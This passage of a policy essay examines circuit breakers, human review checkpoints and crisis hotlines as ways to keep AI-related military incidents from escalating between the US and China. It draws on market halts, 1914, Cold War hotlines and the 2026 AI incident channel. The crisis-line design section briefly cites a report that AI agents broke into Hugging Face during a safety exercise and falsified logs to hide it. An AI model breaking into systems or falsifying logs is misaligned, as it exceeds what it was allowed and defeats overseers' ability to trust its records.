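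The New York Stock Exchange had something closer to a one-sided checkpoint. When a share's price moved far enough, the exchange switched it from automatic to manual trading so that a designated dealer could look for more buyers and sellers. Other exchanges kept trading the share automatically. According to CME Group, Procter & Gamble and Accenture entered this slow mode within a minute of the low point in E-minis, and 3M did so about five minutes after the low. All three kept falling as orders went to other markets that may have had fewer buyers. At one point Procter & Gamble was down about 36%.

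It is less certain that the slow mode caused these falls. CME Group was comparing another exchange's safeguard with its own, and the shares were already falling when the slow mode began. Schapiro told the Senate that some people thought the slow mode drove orders away, while others thought it attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

The exchanges had two remedies that armed forces lack. Unlike a missile strike, a trade can be cancelled afterwards, and the exchanges cancelled trades in 326 securities made at prices at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. The SEC also had authority over all the American stock exchanges, so it could enforce a shared rule. Within two weeks, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator had proposed that every market pause trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by more than 10% in five minutes.

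### When one exchange halts and others carry on

One-sided halts look better in later research on European exchanges than in the New York case. In *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, Clapham, Gomber and Panz examined 2,337 interruptions in trading of leading German shares between January 2011 and September 2015. Each time, after an unusually large price movement, the main German trading system, Xetra, stopped continuous trading for a little over two minutes and collected orders for an auction. Three rival venues had no such halt and could have taken Xetra's business.

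Instead, the value of shares traded per minute on the three venues fell by an average of 86%, and their prices varied about a third less than before. The gap between the best buying and selling prices roughly quadrupled, which made trading there expensive. Xetra's share of the remaining trade rose from 66% to 79%.

Clapham and colleagues attribute this to traders' reliance on Xetra. Without its prices, traders were less sure what a share was worth. High-speed firms that normally bought on one venue and sold on another could no longer balance their positions cheaply.

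Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, found much the same across the European Union in a sample of 10,000 shares and other financial instruments from April to December 2016. Investors stopped trading on the smaller markets even though no rule required them to, and the researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker.

The older American evidence is less reassuring. Clapham and colleagues review a 1988 study by Fabozzi and Ma, which found that during New York Stock Exchange halts, trading elsewhere declined but prices there moved more sharply. In a 2011 study, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that when a share's opening in New York was delayed, trading elsewhere increased, at much higher cost and with larger price swings. The length of the halts may explain part of the difference, since traders can easily wait two minutes for an auction but may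 not want to wait through a long delay.

A military rival might also wait briefly if it needed to know what the other side would do, for example when deciding whether to answer a limited strike. But unlike a trader, who needs a buyer to sell a share, a rival can often act without the other side's cooperation. A navy can attack a fleet that isn't responding, for instance. The calm on the smaller European markets is therefore weak evidence that a hostile state would stay calm during a pause.

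Even a harmless trading halt may only postpone a price movement. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, describes nights when S&P 500 futures had reached their limit on price changes but a fund that tracks the same index kept trading. Every time the limit was lifted, futures moved to the price implied by the fund. Optiver has a stake in the argument because it wants exchanges to coordinate their limits. Its point still applies to checkpoints, since a recommendation can go out of date during a review. The system should therefore update the evidence during the pause and alert the reviewer to any important changes.

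### Hurrying to act before the halt

A halt can also affect people before it starts. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a mathematical model that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier for fear of being shut out. This can make prices move more and so help trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

This may have happened in China in January 2016. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the main index rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the change reached 7%. It came into force on 1 January and halted trading on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. On 7 January it ended the day's trading after half an hour. *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reports that the regulator suspended the rule that evening and said it had amplified volatility.

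Guillaumie and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that investors rushed to sell before prices reached the published threshold. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, since Hong Kong shares also lost 7% that week. Guillaumie and colleagues find no clear evidence on whether publishing thresholds generally makes markets more or less stable.

A battlefield halt tied to a published level of fighting could have a similar effect, because an attacker would want to take as much as possible before reaching that level. A one-sided checkpoint is less likely to make the rival hurry, since it never stops the rival, but it could make commanders on its own side hurry. If approval were required only after the government declared a crisis, an officer who expected the declaration in an hour would have a reason to act now. A checkpoint that applies all the time avoids this, though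 it adds work in quiet periods.

Xetra's rules suggest a way to make a pause harder to exploit. Xetra doesn't tell traders how large a price movement will trigger an interruption, and it ends each interruption at a random moment within a 30-second window. A government could announce that it has a checkpoint without publishing how long reviews take. A rival then couldn't be sure of completing an attack during the pause. It might still take the risk, and keeping the length secret wouldn't reassure a rival that was only frightened.

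### July 1914

Europe's governments had the opposite problem in the summer of 1914, when their generals told them that waiting was too dangerous. After the heir to its throne was murdered, Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it on 28 July. Russia supported Serbia, Germany supported Austria-Hungary, and France was Russia's ally. To fight a major war, each of these powers had to mobilise by calling up reservists and moving them to the border by rail. This took days or weeks, and military staffs had planned the train schedules long in advance.

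Delay looked dangerous to each power for a different reason. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia's slower army was fully ready, so it lost some of that time each day Russia mobilised and Germany didn't. Russia thought it had to start early because it mobilised slowly. Austria-Hungary wanted to deal with Serbia before Russia could intervene in strength. Joseph Joffre, the French army's commander, warned his government on 31 July that each day's delay would mean giving up 15 to 20 kilometres of territory.

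Tsar Nicholas II of Russia briefly slowed his country's mobilisation alone in July 1914. On 29 July he approved general mobilisation, but he cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor and allowed only partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. His foreign minister and generals insisted that partial mobilisation would disrupt the plans for a general one. Nicholas gave in the next afternoon and approved general mobilisation again. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

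The tsar's refusal has a lot in common with a checkpoint. He had the authority to stop an escalatory recommendation and did so, although the advice came from officers rather than a machine. The refusal lasted less than a day, and it was hard for Germany to see because Russia was still calling up troops for the partial mobilisation. The tsar also relied on the generals who wanted to mobilise to tell him the risk of waiting. A reviewer would have the same difficulty if their only estimate of that risk came from the system under review.

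Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered. A. J. P. Taylor gave them much of the blame for the war. Marc Trachtenberg later argued that the leaders understood what mobilisation would mean and were not simply swept along by it. If he is right, a longer pause would have given them more time for diplomacy but might not have changed their minds.

### Who could see the delay, and who could use it

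| Case | Could others see the slowing? | Could they gain by carrying on? | Who had authority over everyone involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers off alert, 1991 | Partly | Very little, with American submarines at sea | Nobody |
| E-mini pause, 2010 | Yes | No, because the contract traded nowhere else | The exchange, for that contract |
| New York slow mode, 2010 | Yes | Yes, by trading elsewhere | The SEC, but the exchanges had different rules |
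| Xetra interruptions, 2011–2015 | Yes | Little, without Xetra's prices | Regulators, but the other venues had no matching halt |
| Russia's cancelled order, 1914 | Barely | Yes, because Germany's plan relied on Russia being slow | Nobody |

How much the other side could gain by continuing seems to matter most. Bush had no authority over Soviet forces, and Xetra's halts did not bind its competitors, but in both cases the others had little to gain by continuing. The New York Stock Exchange's slowdown was visible, but that was not enough because traders could send their orders elsewhere. Imposing a pause on everyone, as in the E-mini case, solves this problem, but no authority can do that to both the United States and China. These are only a few well-known cases, and each has other possible explanations, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

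The comparison suggests that, for a military checkpoint, it is better to reduce what a rival could gain during the pause than to try to prove that the pause exists. Physical delay can sometimes help with both. If an air force stores bombs away from its aircraft and needs two hours to load them, it can complete a one-hour review during that time without adding to the delay. A rival may also be able to see that the aircraft are not ready. However, the air force would be slower to respond to a real attack, and loading the bombs before the review ended could alarm the rival.

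## Whether crisis lines are used and answered

Some mistakes will get past any checkpoint or delay. When one does, a crisis line gives the side that made it a chance to explain before the rival responds.

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous system that malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. American officers can see that nobody ordered its behaviour, but Chinese officers see only an American drone behaving strangely. The Americans could send a message explaining that the behaviour was unintended, where the drone is likely to go next, and whether Washington would object if the Chinese shot it down. But they would first have to notice the malfunction and admit it quickly.

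### The Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by commercial telegraph. Ruhl quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that his staff "could only pray" the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct link. It carried text instead of speech, which gave leaders time to read a message carefully before replying.

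The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. One of these messages is probably the best historical example of what an AI incident line is meant to do. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel said was a mistake. An American carrier sent aircraft to the scene, and Soviet or Egyptian observers could easily have thought that the United States was joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

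Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved American warships closer to Syria. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the line to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, and Carter publicly called this untrue. The equipment worked in both cases, but the messages didn't bring the two governments closer together.

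Freeman and McFarland (2026) write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that the two governments used the hotline dozens of times. They quote Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who in 1983 called it "invaluable in major crises". That judgement is hard to check because most crisis messages are classified, as Ruhl points out, and nobody knows how the same crises would have gone without the line.

The hotline agreement let each leader decide when to send a message. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 also required each government to notify the other immediately of any accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and to warn of planned missile launches towards the other's territory. Ruhl would like Washington and Beijing to sign an equivalent agreement for AI.

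### Forces that meet every day

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 relied on naval officers rather than national leaders. Historians usually cite a fall from more than 100 dangerous incidents a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. The agreement probably contributed to this fall, particularly since it happened even though the Soviet navy was growing and its ships had more chances to meet American ones. But relations had also improved for much of the 1970s, and the figures depend on what each navy chose to report as an incident.

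The agreement was less useful when one side meant to cause the incident. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The American ships had entered Soviet territorial waters to assert a right of passage that the Soviet Union did not recognise, so each navy knew what the other was doing.

American and Russian officers had a busier line for Syria, where both countries were flying combat missions. From October 2015 it connected an American air operations centre in Qatar with a Russian base in Syria. On 17 September 2016, aircrews from the American-led coalition attacked a position near Deir ez-Zor that they believed was held by Islamic State but was held by men fighting for the Syrian government, Russia's ally.

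A Russian officer called to report the mistake, but his usual contact was away from the phone, so he waited instead of giving the message to somebody else. According to the American military's investigation, the wait lasted 27 minutes, during which the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes. American officers had also given the Russians the wrong location before the raid, so the Russians had no reason to object in time. A line can be open, staffed and regularly used and still be too slow to stop most of the damage.

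The line worked better for warnings that officers could plan in advance. In April 2017 the United States used it to tell Russia that cruise missiles were about to hit a Syrian air base where Russian personnel were stationed. Russia afterwards announced it was suspending the arrangement, but the two militaries kept talking.

In February 2018 a column of fighters attacked a post in eastern Syria that housed American troops. American officers called the Russians, who said the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft then bombed the column and killed Russian mercenaries, though estimates of how many vary widely. The Russian officers may have lied, or they may not have known what the mercenaries were doing. The second possibility is especially worrying for AI incidents, because an honest officer may not know what an automated system has done.

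### India's accidental missile launch

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile. It flew for just under seven minutes and crashed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It had no live warhead, and nobody died.

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, already had direct lines between senior army officers and between their foreign ministries. As far as the public record shows, India used neither to warn Pakistan of the launch. Pakistan's military announced the incident the next day, and India did not publicly admit to an accidental launch until 11 March. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles or accidents.

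India has not fully explained the silence. Its officers may not have known at first where the missile had gone, may have lacked the authority to tell a rival about it, or may have been embarrassed. Pakistan's restraint seems to have mattered more than any hotline. A single missile that hit nothing important, when the two countries weren't fighting, didn't look much like the start of a war. The same missile might have been harder to ignore during a crisis.

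This case also shows that either side, not just the rival, can fail to use a crisis line. The government that made the mistake has to make the first call, and it may have its own reasons to keep quiet.

### The calls China did not answer

Washington and Beijing have several hotlines. They agreed on a presidential phone link in 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008. They added video to the defence link in 2015 and set up a cybercrime hotline in 2016. Freeman and McFarland collected the best-known cases in which American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts through these lines or by other means.

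| Event | Attempt to communicate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Clinton called President Jiang | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| Collision between a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter, 2001 | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | It took the call after 12 hours |
| Chinese seizure of a US underwater drone, 2016 | The US Navy radioed the Chinese ship | The crew acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
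| Chinese fears of a US attack, 2020 | General Milley used the defence link | His counterpart took the call |
| House Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Defense Secretary Austin and Milley tried to reach their counterparts | They could not reach them |
| US downing of a Chinese balloon, 2023 | Austin requested a call on the defence link | China refused |

This is a poor record, but it is weaker evidence about accidents than it seems, because only the bombing and the collision resemble the incidents that an AI channel would handle. In 2022 and 2023 China was angry about deliberate American actions, so Austin had no malfunction to explain. The seizure in 2016 was a deliberate act by China.

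The embassy bombing, which killed three Chinese journalists, is a close parallel. American officials said that planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but outdated maps and databases had placed it at the embassy's address. Many people in China never believed this explanation, and a government that doubts a claim of database error may be just as sceptical of a claim of chatbot error. But China did not retaliate militarily while its leader was refusing the call, so an unanswered line does not by itself lead to war.

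The balloon incident also shows that American officials may not believe China's explanation of an event. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course. American officials called it a surveillance craft, and the United States shot it down.

China seems more willing to take a call when it wants to know what the United States is about to do than when it expects an American complaint. In 2020 Chinese officials apparently feared that President Trump would start a conflict before the election. Ruhl quotes Milley's reported promise to his Chinese counterpart that if the United States were going to attack, "I'm going to call you ahead of time."

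The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) allows either side to request a call without notice in a crisis, and to propose another officer if the first is unavailable. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, count the link's requirement of 48 hours' notice among the reasons for a new channel, but that requirement applies only to ordinary calls. The mechanism's main weakness is that it is voluntary. The side that receives a request should answer within 24 hours, but it may decline the call.

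The two militaries also hold regular talks on avoiding collisions, under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. The talks can help crews agree on safe behaviour, but they depend on political relations. China suspended them after Pelosi's visit, according to the South China Morning Post. They have since resumed, and Dang (2026) reports that a round in Hawaii was the first military contact after the Trump-Xi summit in May. Robson (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said in July that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years". That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that contact would continue in a crisis, when China has usually broken it off.

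### Why Beijing is wary of crisis lines

Chinese officials have a serious argument for avoiding these lines, which Freeman and McFarland summarise as "seatbelts for speeders". American warships and spy planes regularly operate near China's coast, while Chinese ones seldom operate near America's. China therefore blames dangerous encounters on the American decision to send forces there. If a line makes an accident less likely to lead to war, those operations become safer and the United States may carry out more of them. Agreeing on procedures for the encounters would also imply that the operations are legitimate, when China wants them to stop.

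Jervis made the same point when he remarked that drivers in a game of Chicken would go faster if they had better brakes. This logic also explains why Chinese officials see a hotline as a distraction and would rather discuss what they call the root cause, which in their view is Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and core interests.

American officials reply that their forces operate in international waters and airspace, where they have a legal right to be, and would do so with or without a hotline. China has left American calls unanswered for more than two decades and the operations have not stopped, which gives this claim some support. Beijing could answer that Washington would have run more operations if it had felt safer, which is difficult to disprove.

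The Soviet Union also disliked American ships near its coast, but it still signed the 1972 agreement. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, thinks the comparison is misleading because the superpowers were roughly equal in military strength, whereas China and the United States are not. If he is right, China may become more interested in such agreements as its navy grows and spends more time near other countries' coasts.

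Other explanations have less to do with American behaviour. Chinese strategists have written about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring call could waste such an opportunity. Officials below the top leadership may also be afraid to speak to Americans before their leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A better procedure might help if officials are waiting for instructions, but it won't persuade a leader who is deliberately refusing the call.

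With AI, Beijing may be the side that most needs to explain itself, if a Chinese system malfunctions or a criminal group takes over a commercial one. Karson and Koh would therefore limit a channel to such shared risks and leave clearly hostile acts by either government to other lines. But Beijing could reasonably worry that the United States might send a drone to test Chinese defences and then blame a malfunction. For incidents near China's coast, Beijing would still see an AI channel as making it safer for the United States to take risks.

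### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has one sentence on the AI incident channel announced during Xi's visit to Washington, saying that the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version is similar, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

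Neither government has publicly defined an incident, named the offices that would run the channel, or accepted a duty to reply. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. It is also unclear whether the channel would handle military incidents at all.

Xinhua's text mentions a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two militaries would conclude "as soon as possible". China seems to be the keener side, which is surprising given the history of unanswered calls. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report of 16 November, says that Beijing proposed the memorandum and that talks were moving slowly because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover.

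This doesn't necessarily mean China would answer more calls. Freeman and McFarland observe that Beijing has often been willing to negotiate crisis lines, especially to repair relations after a confrontation, but has then ignored them during the next one. Even so, American officials can't fairly blame China alone for the delay.

US and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to the Pentagon's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry described an "in-depth exchange of views" on avoiding miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Neither account announces a new procedure.

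The November summit in Shenzhen does not seem to have settled much either. Bessent said on 10 November that he planned to discuss a direct channel for serious incidents, but VOA noted that he didn't say whether one was operating. On 5 December the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for crisis hotlines between the West and China. Hà Nội Mới's report on the speech, *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, notes that Washington and Beijing still have not announced whether their channel is working. Neither government appears to have announced a signed military memorandum.

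### How to design the channel

A government must first decide when to send a message. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission.

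Neither trigger is quite right for military crises. If American forces had boarded the Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's error, neither would have applied, because the incident wouldn't have required a large-scale response and no AI agent would have broken into anything. A better test for armed forces is whether the rival could mistake the act for a deliberate attack or provocation. This test would produce some unnecessary messages, and officers would sometimes have to admit mistakes that the rival hadn't noticed. But the rival can ignore a message it didn't need, and it may assume the worst if it doesn't get one it did need.

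Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel, because military contacts are often the first to be cut when relations worsen. They suggest the U.S. State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the government. Their Chinese equivalents would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China. But a diplomat may take too long to find out what a navy's drone is doing. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would adapt the existing defence lines for military AI in the physical world, which seems more practical for drones and ships.

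Both ends of a crisis line need technical staff on duty at all hours who can tell a malfunction from an attack. They also need permission to accept a message from anyone on the other side's roster, or the delay at Deir ez-Zor could happen again.

Text has several advantages over a phone call. Freeman and McFarland discuss Ruhl's proposal for a text-based line on which an official could acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. That might suit the Chinese system well, because a junior officer could at least let the sender know that somebody had read the message, without seeming to negotiate with a foreign government.

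A standard form for crisis messages would save time and reduce translation errors. After a drone malfunction, for example, the first message might give the time and place, state that nobody ordered the drone to approach, and say whether its weapons still work. The sender should also predict what the drone will do next and promise another message within ten minutes. The first message can leave out the cause, since investigators may need days to find it and a confident early explanation that turned out to be wrong would make the next message harder to believe.

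Authentication can show who sent a message over a crisis line, but not whether the message is true. On the 1963 link, each government supplied the code tapes for its own messages, so neither had to reveal its secret ciphers. Modern digital signatures can prove that a message came from the right office and that nobody altered it, which is useful when anyone can fake a general's voice.

A government could support its explanation with technical records, but these might reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit. The records may also be wrong. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government that relied on falsified logs could unknowingly send its rival a false account.

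Some incidents will begin inside companies, which may know about them long before any government does. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Companies may resist because a report could harm their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. Karson and Koh would start building the channel before these rules are complete, since the channel and the rules could both take years. Starting early seems sensible for military systems, because the government should already have most of the information about them.

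The two governments should also agree on response times. For an urgent message, the equipment could confirm delivery within seconds, and a duty officer could acknowledge it within five minutes. The officer might then have 30 minutes to say whether a senior commander has seen it. These figures are illustrative, but limits this short would be far more useful in a crisis than the 24 hours allowed for an ordinary request on the defence link. Neither government could force the other to comply, but an annual review of late and missing replies would at least show any pattern.

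Regular use is probably the best way to keep the channel working. Operators of the Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour, often passages from literature. Karson and Koh also want routine exchanges, so that the first real emergency isn't the first time the two teams have spoken. Some tests should check whether a message reaches a commander as well as the duty desk. Tests need clear labels so that nobody mistakes one for a real report.

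### Whether the rival believes the message

Suppose an American drone sinks a Chinese patrol boat, and Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance it was an accident. They expect the United States to report 90% of real accidents and to falsely claim an accident after 60% of deliberate attacks. (All of these figures are invented.) When the United States sends a message calling the sinking an accident, their estimate of that chance should rise to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. That may be too small a change to stop a counterattack.

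The explanation becomes much more convincing if the United States also does something an attacker would avoid. It could withdraw its other drones from the area, or tell China how to disable the one that fired. If Chinese leaders think a deliberate attacker would do this only 5% of the time, their estimate that the explanation is true should rise to about 95%. But the side that withdraws is weaker for a while, and its rival might take advantage.

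Silence also affects what the rival believes. With the same figures, if no message arrives, the Chinese estimate that the incident was an accident should fall from 50% to 20%. If a line is normally used after accidents, failing to use it therefore becomes more dangerous. If American officers don't notice the malfunction for an hour, or Chinese operators don't pass on the message, Chinese leaders may take the silence as evidence of an attack.

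A line that the rival ignores still has some use, because somebody may read the message, and the sender can repeat it in public or through another government. But these are weak substitutes for a reply, because the sender can't tell whether the explanation reached the people deciding how to respond. The sender may start preparing for a counterattack, and the rival could see those preparations as proof that the explanation was false.

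### Exchanges that last seconds

Even a trusted line takes time to use. Somebody has to notice the malfunction, confirm that it wasn't an authorised attack, get permission to report it and write the message. Somebody else has to translate it and take it to a commander. Doing all of this in ten minutes would be very fast, but India's missile crashed in less time than that. A rival that didn't wait could make several moves before the explanation arrived.

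Software could send a malfunction notice in under a second, but this would help only if the rival's weapons held their fire when they received it. No sensible commander would allow that, because an attacker could send false notices to switch off the defences. For the fastest exchanges, governments therefore have to rely on measures taken beforehand, such as keeping armed drones farther apart or announcing planned launches.

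In slower exchanges, a crisis line can be more useful if the side receiving the message waits before responding. An American reviewer who spends ten minutes on a recommendation to retaliate gives Chinese officers ten minutes to report that their drone malfunctioned. China gets this time even if it has no checkpoint of its own, but in that case American officers who have to explain an accident to Beijing can't count on the same delay.
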